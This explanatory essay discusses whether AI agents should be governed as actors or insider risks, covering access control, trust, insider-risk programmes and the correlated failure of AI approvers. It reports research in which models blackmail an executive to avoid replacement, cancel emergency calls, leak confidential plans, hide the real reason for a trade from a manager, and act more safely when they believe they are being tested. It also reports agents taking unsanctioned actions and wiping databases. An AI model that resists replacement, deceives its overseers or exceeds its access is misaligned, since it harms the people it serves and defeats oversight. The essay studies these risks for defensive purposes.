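# Treating AI systems as actors to be trusted, governed and monitored, and where that view fails in security practice

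## What it means to treat an AI system as an actor

An AI agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions through software tools with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can open a mailbox, query a database or send a payment, so its errors can have consequences beyond a single conversation, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* points out. Companies now give agents their own logins, and the people who secure company systems disagree about whether to treat them as actors or tools. On the actor view, an AI system is a distinct party that holds access, receives trust and needs watching, much like an employee or an account holder. On the tool view, it is software, and the people who build, configure and use it are responsible for its behaviour.

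Suppose a retailer connects an agent to its customer-service mailbox. A customer writes that she has moved, that her parcel went to the old address and that she wants her money back. Without any staff involvement, the agent reads the message, finds her in the customer database, changes the address on her record, issues a refund and writes a reply.

The retailer's security team could treat this agent as a program, testing it before release and repairing it when it fails. The team could also treat it as an account, with a login, a list of permissions and an expiry date, or as a colleague, with a job description and a supervisor. The choice affects who is responsible for the agent and what kinds of problems they look for.

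### What the computer system checks

The database has to identify the agent before answering it. An identity is the record a computer system uses to tell one user, program or agent from another. According to *AI Agents Are Eroding the Foundations of Cybersecurity* (Mastrogiacomo, 2025), there were for decades two kinds: human identities for employees, partners and customers, and machine identities for scripts that repeat a fixed task such as a nightly backup. Mastrogiacomo wants a third kind for agents. He is chief strategy officer at SPHERE, an identity-security company, so he is an interested party.

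The agent proves its identity by presenting a secret, often a temporary token from a login service. Checking that secret is called authentication. Authorization then determines what the identity may do. The retailer's agent, for example, may read customer records and edit addresses but may not open the payroll. Authentication checks only the credential, so it doesn't detect when the agent follows hidden instructions in a customer's email, an attack called prompt injection. The agent still presents the same valid token.

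Delegation means giving another party some of your authority so it can act on your behalf. Suppose a clerk named Dana asks the agent to clear her backlog. The quick way is to let the agent log in as Dana, but then the log records Dana as having changed four hundred addresses in an afternoon, and the agent can access everything she can. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* advises against this and recommends a separate, managed identity for every agent. The retailer could then record that the agent was working for Dana and grant it only those of her permissions that the backlog requires.

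That last step applies least privilege, the rule of giving each user or program only the access its task needs. Companies find this rule hard to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* describes how business teams tend to grant an agent broad permissions so that nothing gets in the way of a pilot, then leave them in place when the pilot becomes daily work. By then nobody is clearly responsible for reviewing them. The agent's tools matter as well as its access to data. An agent that summarises job applications may have modest access to files and still be able to send them out of the company if someone has given it a general-purpose scripting tool.

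Zero trust is a security design that checks each request and grants nothing because of network location or past approval. With this design, the retailer's database would check the agent's token at the lookup and again at the change of address, even though both requests come from inside the company. The design cannot catch a bad request that falls within the rules. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the token is valid, the amount is under the limit and the log looks ordinary. SC Media's *AI agents have broken the security perimeter* likewise argues that when support agents pull account details and issue refunds, an identity system cannot judge whether a piece of retrieved data should have influenced the next step.

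### The argument in steps

Writers who favour the actor view seldom lay their reasoning out in order. It comes to something like this:

1. The agent holds access to things of value.
2. It chooses its own steps towards a goal that someone else has set.
3. Nobody can fully predict those choices from its design or its record.
4. It can cause harm with the access it already has, without anyone breaking in.

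Therefore the organisation must identify the agent, limit what it can do and watch it while it works.

Much of this is true of ordinary software. A backup script can often read every file a company owns, using a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. Software has also long caused harm without an intruder. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

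An agent differs from a script because it can choose its own steps. An ordinary program branches too, but a programmer wrote the branches beforehand and another programmer can read them. At the retailer, the model itself produced the sequence "find the order, compare the two addresses, then refund" in response to one email, and it may produce a different sequence for the next.

Unpredictability is more a matter of degree. Conventional software also surprises its owners, but an engineer can usually reproduce the fault and find the line of code responsible. Systems that learn from data were harder to predict well before anyone gave them tools. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction model from the health-software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed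 antibiotics. The model did not choose any steps, so its failure suggests that unpredictability comes with machine learning generally, and that the power to act gives it more serious consequences.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. At that average rate, a team that tried the task five times before deployment would have seen nothing wrong about two times in three. The rate will not transfer to an agent handling a customer-service mailbox, because the task was a hacking exercise and 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. But a short trial could miss rare misbehaviour in a mailbox just as easily.

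These premises support a narrower conclusion than the word "actor" suggests. An agent's access and capacity for harm are enough to justify giving it an identity, tight permissions and a log, and careful companies review their service accounts for the same reason. Because the agent also chooses its own steps and is unpredictable, nobody can approve its behaviour once and for all, so the checking has to continue while it runs. None of the premises involves a motive, a duty or an ability to answer for what one has done. All four are also true of a guard dog loose in a warehouse at night, which its owner fences in and watches but does not treat as an employee.

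### A new actor, an old discipline, or a piece of software

Mastrogiacomo makes the fullest case that agents are a new class of actor. He argues that enterprise security assumes that an identity stays with the same party, that someone intends each act of access, and that behaviour follows patterns. He thinks agents undermine all three assumptions. His point about patterns is well founded, since an agent that works around the clock and varies its method gives monitoring software no routine to compare against. His claim that agents without guardrails can reprogram their own operating logic goes beyond what most deployed agents do. Their underlying model stays fixed while they work, and what changes is the text they have read and the notes they keep.

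His remedy borrows from personnel management, giving each agent a named human owner, structured onboarding, regular performance reviews and a retirement date. Infosecurity Magazine, which calls agents "first-class actors", adds a check on intent. Software should compare each action with the organisation's policy, the developer's design and the user's request, and block the action if it doesn't fit them, even if the agent's permissions allow it. In principle, this would prevent the refund to the wrong customer. But someone would still have to state the intent precisely enough for software to test against, which is much harder than listing permissions.

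Peter Vincent, founder of the platform Outerlimit and another interested party, accepts that agents are new but rejects the comparison with staff. He allows that the term "digital employee" helps to explain the technology, but objects that companies then try to secure agents with frameworks designed for people. He argues that an agent pursues its objective without an employee's natural sense that some possible actions are inappropriate. In his view, the model's developer cannot supply that sense, because a step that is harmless at a software company may break the rules at a bank. He wants each action checked against the organisation's own policy.

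Other practitioners think existing identity and access management will be enough once companies extend it to agents. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. She works for Mimecast, a security vendor, so some of those who say the risks are not new also have a commercial interest. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, likewise wants security teams to reframe what they already know. After a run of incidents with agents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that following established security fundamentals "remains essential" (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models*, 2026). He added that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

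The pilot that keeps its broad permissions is good evidence for this position. Infosecurity Magazine compares it to overprivileged service accounts and forgotten API keys (the secrets programs use to log in to one another), and concludes that agents expose and accelerate these weaknesses but don't create them. Yet the same article calls agents "a new class of privileged non-human identity". Mastrogiacomo believes that most organisations could govern agents largely by repurposing systems they own. The only things he lists as missing are a way to find agents that arrive inside other vendors' products, readable records of why an agent acted, and an automatic way to stop one.

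The two camps agree more than their headlines suggest. They disagree about whether access control can be extended to judging whether a permitted action made sense. This was never a serious question for service accounts, because a program like a backup script does only one job.

Narayanan and Kapoor would stop describing AI systems as actors. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and deny that viewing it as a humanlike intelligence is accurate or useful. They say developers and deployers should bear the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. They still keep much of the security programme, including least privilege, access controls, auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, and designs that let a person reverse what the system has done. They take these measures from cybersecurity and older branches of engineering, and applying them does not require deciding whether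 an AI system is an actor.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the others on how much judgement to leave to the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the difference lies in how the email is later used. They argue that giving the model enough information about the user to make a guess would violate least privilege and open new routes for data theft. The retailer faces the same trade-off. An agent with a customer's full history might judge her refund claim better, but it would have more to leak if someone manipulated it. In a follow-up guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power should be outside the system, where improvements to its own design cannot remove them.

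*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) makes the plainest case that calling AI an actor hides the people responsible. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on and regulates its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. In her view, people who speak of machine agency therefore take agency away from human beings and, in effect, hand it to whoever designs and controls the machine. She is criticizing public intellectuals and theorists of human-AI collaboration, and a security engineer could fairly answer that "actor" in an access log implies none of this. The worry still matters in practice. Steven Swift, managing director of the firm Suzu Labs, told Information Security Buzz that even where a human is supposed to be accountable for an agentic system, it is "extremely easy" to deflect the blame. Accountability here means having to explain an act,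 repair the harm and bear the penalty. Whatever the law makes of such deflection, saying "the agent did it" can end a company's internal inquiry too early.

The tool view also has weak points. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, to which Narayanan and Kapoor compare it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technology because its effects are gradual. That is mostly an argument about the pace of social change, and it matters less to someone securing a mailbox. How companies behave is a bigger problem for the tool view. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's argument that catastrophic failure is unlikely relies on organisations demanding reliable performance in less critical settings before they grant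 access to consequential decisions. In the pilot with broad permissions, the company grants access first and gets evidence of reliability later or never.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on responsibility has not changed since 2025, but on the technical question of securing agents they now sound closer to those who call agents new. In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their developers' control, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They added that securing agents is not a solved problem and takes more than applying thirty-year-old methods to a new domain.

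### Trust, reliance and access

Writers on all sides discuss whether to trust AI agents, but they use the word "trust" in different senses. In security practice, to trust a party is to grant it access to things of value. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's protection, so the label describes exposure and doesn't imply that the component is reliable. Vincent calls the usual arrangement "delegated trust", in which the company establishes trust in an identity and then extends it to whatever that identity does. Zero trust still grants trust, but only for a single request at a time. When the database accepts the agent's new address, the retailer is still exposed to whatever the agent has written there.

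Philosophers usually hold that trust requires more than reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as accepting vulnerability to another's ill will, or lack of good will, without expecting either. Reliance means counting on something to work, without attributing good will or obligation to it. Baier gives the example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him.

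Baier also thought of trust as entrusting, or leaving something one cares about in another's charge with some discretion over how to look after it. This fits the retailer's agent rather well, because the agent has charge of the customer records and latitude in handling them. The part of her account about goodwill does not fit. If the agent ruins the records, it has failed but has not betrayed the retailer. If anyone has been betrayed, it is the customers, by the retailer.

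Mark Ryan applied such distinctions to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a reply to the European Commission's expert group, which had called for "trustworthy AI". He separates three accounts of trust. An affective account requires the trusted party to have feelings towards the one who trusts, and a normative account requires that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. A rational account requires only a well-founded prediction that the party will perform, which AI can satisfy, but Ryan argues that this is only reliance. He concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

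Ryan's argument succeeds partly because of how he defines trust. An economist who defines trust as a calculated bet on someone's behaviour will not accept that the rational account describes something other than trust. A security team can accept Ryan's definition with little practical effect, since a permission list requires only reliance. His point about responsibility holds under either definition. When a company says it trusted its agent, it is describing its own decision to grant access, and it remains responsible for that decision.

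Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes two kinds of trust in *AI and Trust* (2023). Interpersonal trust rests on knowing someone's character and intentions. Social trust lets strangers deal with one another because laws, institutions and security technology make their behaviour reliable enough. A passenger who gets into a stranger's taxi relies on social trust. Schneier expects people to confuse the two by treating a company's AI service as a friend, and he expects companies to profit from the confusion. He wants regulation to apply to the people and corporations that control AI systems.

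His distinction helps to show what is lost when an agent takes over a clerk's work. The retailer may hardly know its clerks, but it relies on social trust because a clerk who sells customer records can lose her job and face prosecution. Vincent makes a related point in *The key to agentic security*, that people care about their careers, colleagues and reputations, that organisations use these incentives to assess risk, and that none of this applies reliably to agents. Laws and penalties can still apply to the company that runs the agent or the developer that trained it, but they give the agent itself no dependable reason to behave. Programmes against insider risk, the harm that people with legitimate access may cause, have long treated a grudge or a debt as a warning sign. An agent has neither, so such a programme has little evidence to use except the agent's behaviour.

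## Two proposals to manage AI as an insider risk

Governments designed insider-risk programmes for their staff. In the United States, a 2011 executive order told departments with access to classified information to set up programmes to detect and prevent insider threats. *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (Obama, 2012) then listed what each programme needed, including central analysis of warning signs, monitoring of employees' use of classified networks, awareness training, and protection for staff privacy and civil liberties. The current handbook, *Insider Threat Guide* (National Insider Threat Task Force, 2024), advises departments to involve human resources, lawyers, privacy officials and whistleblower-protection officials, because these programmes examine employees' personal as well as professional activities.

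Two groups have proposed extending this work to AI systems. Paul Martin, who once ran Britain's national authority on protective security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, borrow ideas from personnel security and say where the comparison with people fails. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, want the US government to treat the models it deploys as insiders.

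### From "person" to "entity"

The 2012 US policy defined the insider threat by its results, as the risk that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security through espionage, terrorism or unauthorised disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* objected that this grouped very different acts together. A leaker and a spy may copy the same file for different reasons, and an agency that wants to prevent both leaks and spying has to understand those reasons.

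Later definitions were broader still. INSA (2015), a US intelligence and security association, included people who once had access and added physical violence to the list of harms. In Britain, NPSA, the authority Martin used to run under an earlier name, made a larger change in May 2023. It had defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access, or intends to. It now includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, whatever they do with it, because its research indicated that staff also cause harm unintentionally. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, is similarly broad and distinguishes accidents and negligence from deliberate harm.

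In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) stay closer to the older British wording. They define a human insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ...". Trust here means access to things the organisation values, and betraying it means exploiting that access or intending to. They write that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition work for AI.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has one definition of *insider* that begins "any person" and another that begins "an entity inside the security perimeter". The "entity" wording goes back to Shirey (2007), *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, long before companies gave language models their own logins.

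NPSA's current definition of an insider is easy to apply to AI systems because it depends only on access. The retailer's customer-service agent becomes an insider when it gets a login. A definition that depends on betrayal is harder to apply, because on Baier's account of trust an AI agent can disappoint people but cannot betray them. Martin and Mercer partly avoid this problem by defining trust as an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions *or* behaviour. An expectation about behaviour alone is close to reliance, which is enough for a security programme.

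Their own examples call for the weaker reading. In one experiment, a language model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip, traded on it despite being told in its prompt that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason when it reported to its manager. Martin and Mercer say this can be explained without an intention to deceive in the human sense. Most people would conclude that they had better do what management says, but the model did not, so management's view had no bearing on how it pursued its goal of making money.

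### What carries over from judging people

Martin and Mercer use four dimensions of trustworthiness from personnel security to assess whether an AI system deserves access. An employee has benign intentions if she means well by her employer, integrity if she generally behaves ethically, competence if she can do the job, and consistency if she reliably does what she says she will. They think integrity, competence and consistency apply reasonably well to AI, but benign intentions are less clear-cut.

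Competence and consistency are the easiest to defend, because the retailer can measure them. It can give its agent a thousand old refund claims and count the mistakes, or submit one claim fifty times and see whether the answer changes. Integrity is more doubtful, because Martin and Mercer treat honesty as an important part of it, yet describe language models as "bullshitters" that neither know nor care whether their output is true. If they are right, a good score on an honesty test is evidence of accuracy but not much evidence of integrity. They also warn that good scores can be dangerous, because users who have seen a model get most things right may stop checking and then miss the one falsehood that does serious damage.

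They go on to compare human and AI insiders on eight characteristics, the first five of which come from an analysis of known human cases:

| Characteristic | Human insider | AI insider |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Acts deliberately or unwittingly | Nearest equivalents are its design, its instructions, or behaviour that nobody planned |
| External influence | Acts alone, or under direction or coercion | An outsider may manipulate or direct it |
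| Covertness | Hides to avoid getting caught | May be harder to detect because it is fast and strange to investigators |
| Timing | Usually turns after joining | May arrive with a harmful tendency or acquire one later |
| Access | Often collects permissions over time | Tends to have more data from the start, and may obtain more |
| Vulnerability | Open to deception, fraud and coercion | Open to manipulation by less well understood means |
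| Physicality | Can sabotage equipment or attack people | Mostly needs other systems to act on physical objects |
| Accountability | Can face legal penalties | Unclear whether it can answer for its acts, or who else should |

The most useful parallel between AI systems and human insiders is when they go wrong. Most known human insiders turn against their employer after they join, so a background check cannot be the only safeguard. An AI system can likewise pass its initial tests and go wrong later because it meets new data, an attacker tampers with it, or well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions (Martin and Mercer call this last cause "prompt-rot"). So even a small change to the retailer's refund prompt deserves new tests.

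The parallel is weaker for covertness. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, stated flatly that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. The later paper, by the same two authors, says only that they might be. It also acknowledges that covertness implies some deception, and deception some intent. An agent can cause unnoticed harm without hiding anything. A security team that assumes concealment may spend its time looking for deception when an ordinary log records the whole episode.

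### Vetting, monitoring and deterrence

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation grants access, in-trust measures come afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture support both.

Vetting is the main pre-trust measure. For a job applicant, it includes checks on identity documents, criminal records, education and past employment, and sometimes on debts and associates. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these maps directly onto an AI system, but they offer analogies. A model card, the document that describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The country where a developer built the model is a little like an applicant's nationality. The data the model learned from is the nearest thing to suspicious associates. An AI system has no criminal record at present, but a body such as the UK's AI Security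 Institute could conceivably keep one.

A model card is only partly comparable to a CV. An employer can ring the university named on a CV, but the company selling a model usually writes its model card, and Martin and Mercer themselves warn about "positive spin" from vendors. The card also describes the model alone, whereas the retailer will give access to a model combined with the retailer's own prompt, tools and permissions. An independent record of misconduct would be more useful, provided it identified the version and set-up involved.

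Psychological assessment transfers to AI even less well. In people, some personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. Research on the "personality" of language models has had patchy results, and since prompts largely shape what a model does, Martin and Mercer find the concept somewhat dubious. They also report that models tuned to follow instructions tend to be more vulnerable to manipulation, so an agent's obedience, though convenient, also makes it easier to misuse.

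Organisations monitor staff through confidential channels for reporting a colleague who is acting strangely, and through software that flags unusual behaviour or blocks data from leaving the network. Martin and Mercer think analogous measures could apply to AI. They suggest that language models from different vendors check one another's outputs, taking the role of colleagues who report concerns. Personnel security also includes aftercare for existing staff, but they leave open what that would mean for a model. They also do not claim to know the warning signs. Practitioners still struggle to identify reliable predictors of insider behaviour in people, and far less research exists on AI systems.

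Deterrence is the part of insider-risk management that transfers least well to AI. It works by making people feel that they will probably be caught and will suffer for it. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the possible consequences for a human wrongdoer as fines, imprisonment, loss of a licence, and court orders to return property or pay compensation. Martin and Mercer's proposed equivalent for AI is to persuade outside attackers that attempts to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public, rather than to threaten the AI system itself. This still deters only people, so it would do nothing about an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

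They come closest to influencing the agent itself when they suggest that some models might become more trustworthy if their prompts told them they were happy employees, loyal to their employer. Even if this worked, the next person to edit the prompt could remove the instruction.

They say less about foundations for AI. Governance transfers fairly easily, since an organisation can appoint somebody to be in charge of its agents. Culture is harder to transfer, because new employees pick up much of what is acceptable from the people around them, and Martin and Mercer note that current AI systems are not inherently social. Somebody would have to write the unwritten rules into the agent's instructions or enforce them from outside the agent.

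Martin and Mercer admit that many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them, and they propose that practitioners work with AI experts on better methods for both humans and machines. They also recommend extreme caution before anyone deploys a fully autonomous system.

### The case for treating government AI as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower audience and makes a stronger claim. The June 2026 memorandum concerns "high-stakes contexts", chiefly US government agencies and their contractors. It uses "misaligned" to describe a model whose goals and behaviour deviate from what its developers or deployers intended.

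They reduce the official definitions of insider risk to a two-part test:

1. The insider has authorised access to information, systems, people or other critical resources.
2. The insider takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not it intends to.

Straightforward evidence supports the first part. AI models now run on the US Department of War's classified networks. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

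The evidence for the second part comes mainly from research settings, where models have passed information to outsiders without telling their operators, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and, in an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, resorted to blackmail. Pistillo and colleagues match each of these behaviours to a category in existing government guidance, such as a leak, a cyber threat or theft of property. Models have also covertly sought access to restricted tools, which the researchers say could make the harm much greater, though they do not count it as an insider risk in itself. They add that models also make mistakes, which could cause accidental disclosure.

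They find that most, though not all, existing US frameworks cover only people. The web version, Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, names three of them: a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act, a Defense Department instruction, and the operating manual for contractors that handle classified information. The manual's text in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, supports this finding by defining an insider as "cleared contractor personnel" with authorised access. The same rule uses "entity" for companies, partnerships and other organisations, so Martin and Mercer's substitution would fail there by making the contractor itself the insider. A drafter who wanted to cover AI agents would have to name them.

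Pistillo and colleagues suggest that, because of this gap, AI models may pose a higher national security risk than staff do. The definitions alone cannot show that, because a model on a government network is also part of a computer system, and the National Insider Threat Task Force points to a NIST catalogue of hundreds of security controls for federal systems. The gap is in the programmes that look for misuse of legitimate access. Its danger depends on how much the NIST controls already catch, which Pistillo and colleagues do not measure in the memorandum.

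The memorandum recommends that agencies do at least three things. They should test models adversarially in the setting where the models will work, to find out whether the models can misuse their access and whether they tend to. They should monitor deployed models continuously, report misaligned actions and block them promptly. They should also add controls that prevent harm even when a model has got past both the tests and the monitoring. The memorandum also calls for a list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, with a procedure for revoking its permissions. Apollo Research has an interest in the first recommendation because this kind of testing is its line of work.

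These are sensible measures, and an engineer who regards AI as a tool could adopt all of them. They most resemble a personnel programme in the list of human precedents, which includes common standards for clearance, continuous vetting, monitoring of user activity, and talking to employees who seem to be heading towards a harmful act. That last measure has no equivalent among the three recommendations. A manager can ask a resentful analyst what is wrong and perhaps fix it. Asking a model why it acted as it did is less useful because, as Martin and Mercer note, the reasoning a model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. People also misreport their reasons, but a manager can still offer them leave or a different job.

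### "Functionally indistinguishable"

The memorandum makes its boldest claim in two forms. Its abstract describes the insider risk from AI models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, and its conclusion states that the models themselves have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. The second claim is an overstatement, for the reasons in Martin and Mercer's comparison, but the first deserves a closer look.

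Treating AI as an insider risk is reasonable as a claim about harm. If a classified cable reaches a newspaper, the damage is the same whether an analyst or an AI agent sent it. An agency can therefore use the same list of critical assets, and the same estimate of the damage from losing them, for both. But similar harms do not imply similar causes or remedies. A warehouse can burn down because of arson or faulty wiring, and a better lock on the door would help only against arson.

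Suppose a company loses its customer database. If an administrator deleted it after being dismissed, the cause may be a grievance of the kind CISA describes, where insiders want to "get even" over lost recognition or a lost job. The company should have closed the account before the dismissal, and it can now go to the police. If an agent deleted the database because it misread an instruction to clear out old records, there was no grievance to notice. The company needs to rewrite the instruction, remove the agent's permission to delete, and test it again before redeploying it. Tight permissions and a good backup would have limited the loss in both cases, and this is the part of the insider comparison that still applies.

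The Federation of American Scientists made a similar complaint about the 2012 policy, which grouped spies with leakers. Adding AI agents makes the group even more varied. Martin and Mercer are more careful on this point, since they say humans and AI systems can have analogous characteristics even where the underlying mechanisms are very different.

Pistillo and colleagues caution that misaligned behaviour in controlled adversarial environments does not necessarily mean that models will behave that way once deployed, but they argue that the capability is reason enough to prepare. They cite, as real-world evidence, press reports of agents that wiped a software company's database, a user's hard drive and an AI researcher's email. Those incidents look like accidents, so they support the "unintentional" half of the definition much better than the comparison with spies. The AI Security Institute's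 cyber tests show that harmful behaviour can get out of a test environment, but not how often it would occur in an agency's daily work.

### When two approvers are the same model

A common protection against human insiders is to require two people to approve a dangerous act. It works because two people are unlikely to go wrong at the same time, but this may not hold when AI agents do the approving.

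To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the retailer requires two approvals before anyone exports the whole customer database, and one employee in 1,000 would approve a harmful export. If two employees decide independently, both will approve a harmful export one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose two AI agents running copies of the same model do the approving. Each also fails once in 1,000, but whatever misleads one misleads the other, so both fail together once in 1,000. The pair of agents would therefore let through, on average, 1,000 times as many harmful exports as the pair of employees, even though each approver is equally reliable individually.

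The chance that both approvers fail equals the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. The second probability is still 1/1,000 if the approvers are independent, but it is 1 if they are copies that always fail together. Real copies would probably fall in between, since they may see different instructions and a model's output usually involves some randomness. If the second copy fails in only a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as independent approvers would.

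Employees are not fully independent either. A junior clerk may sign because her manager has already signed, so one in a million understates the risk with human signers. The retailer can also reduce the overlap between its agents by using models from different vendors, as Martin and Mercer suggest. This would help to the extent that the models have different weaknesses, but their developers may have trained them on much of the same internet text. The retailer should therefore measure how often the models fail together before it multiplies any probabilities.

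However, an employer can put a model through thousands of trial frauds, which would be impossible with a clerk. Martin and Mercer describe language models as endlessly patient and well suited to automated testing. If the agent does fail once in 1,000 times, 3,000 realistic and independent trials have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. Common weaknesses can also be useful, because testers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in every copy, whereas an employer who discovers that one clerk takes bribes learns little about the others.

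The tests' usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the work, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that such awareness can undermine security assessments. It acknowledges elsewhere that not finding dangerous behaviour in a test does not strictly prove its absence. These limits are the best argument for the memorandum's third recommendation, because controls outside the model can still stop the export if the tests have missed something. For the retailer, that might mean keeping a human as one of the two approvers.

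An agent is also easier to log than an employee. An employer can see what staff do on its network but not what they say in person, and the US programme protects their privacy and civil liberties. An agent has no private life to protect, so the retailer can record every message it receives, every tool it uses and every reply it sends. But those records will contain customers' letters and employees' requests, so the retailer still has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

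## Anthropic's experiment on models as insider threats

The blackmail that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from an Anthropic experiment published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, with a subtitle about language models as insider threats. The researchers used "agentic misalignment" to mean that a model chooses a harmful act because the act serves its goal or keeps it running. They gave models access to a company's email and looked for conditions under which the models would act against the company.

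### The mailbox at Summit Bridge

The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the paper at length on his blog, describes initial trials in which Claude Sonnet 3.6, an Anthropic model, oversaw email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The model could view and process every message. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. and install a replacement. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had argued unsuccessfully against the replacement.

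The researchers applied two pressures, a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. They created the conflict by giving the model an aim in its prompt, such as promoting American industry, and then having the company switch to plans that worked against that aim. Anthropic had already disclosed a version of the scenario in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the design left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail.

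The June paper extended the tests to 16 models from several developers. In a deliberately extreme variant, Johnson was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. These are the rates that Willison reproduces for five of the models, each from 100 runs:

| Model | Threatened to reveal the affair | Cancelled the emergency call |
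|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

DeepSeek-R1 made the fewest threats of the five models but cancelled the most calls, so a model's behavior in one scenario was a poor predictor of its behavior in the other.

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), by the legal scholar Peter Salib, describes a third test, in which an apparent competitor emailed the model to ask for confidential plans. The model faced no threat, and the researchers made clear that refusing would not lead to its replacement and that leaking would not improve its standing. Only the conflict of goals remained, yet all 16 models leaked the plans in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did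 so in 99 or 100 per cent.

The threat of replacement alone also led some models to send the blackmail email, even when the prompt described a better-performing replacement with the same goals. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one of 100 runs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The pressures caused the behaviour in the sense that it almost disappeared without them.

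The researchers also tested a written rule, probably the first measure an employer would try. They told the model not to put human safety at risk and not to use people's private affairs as leverage. According to VentureBeat, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent of runs, so the rule alone would not have been enough to protect a company.

In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. These groups depended on the model's own conclusions, so other differences between the runs could have contributed to the gap. Still, the result suggests that a test may understate the danger if the model recognises it as a test.

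### What the rates measure

A rate of 96 in 100 is fairly precise for the situation the researchers built. Chance alone would put the true figure somewhere between about 90 and 98 per cent. But a company wants to know how often its own agent will do such a thing, which also depends on how often the situation arises:

chance of blackmail under these pressures = chance that the situation arises × chance of blackmail once it has arisen

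The experiment estimates only the last of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 100,000 ever learns on the same day that a manager is about to replace it, that the manager has a secret and that persuasion has failed. If 96 per cent of those agents sent the threat, that would be roughly one agent in 104,000 overall. If one agent in 1,000 met that situation, it would be roughly one in 1,040. The result depends heavily on how often agents meet the situation, which nobody measured.

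Salib argues that such situations arise frequently in the real world because companies keep replacing old models with new ones. Replacement is routine, but the rest of the scenario is not. His claim that the researchers nudged the models less than in earlier work is better supported. One earlier prompt included a statement that nothing mattered except the model's goal. The Summit Bridge prompts contained no statement placing the goal above everything else, and some included no explicit goal.

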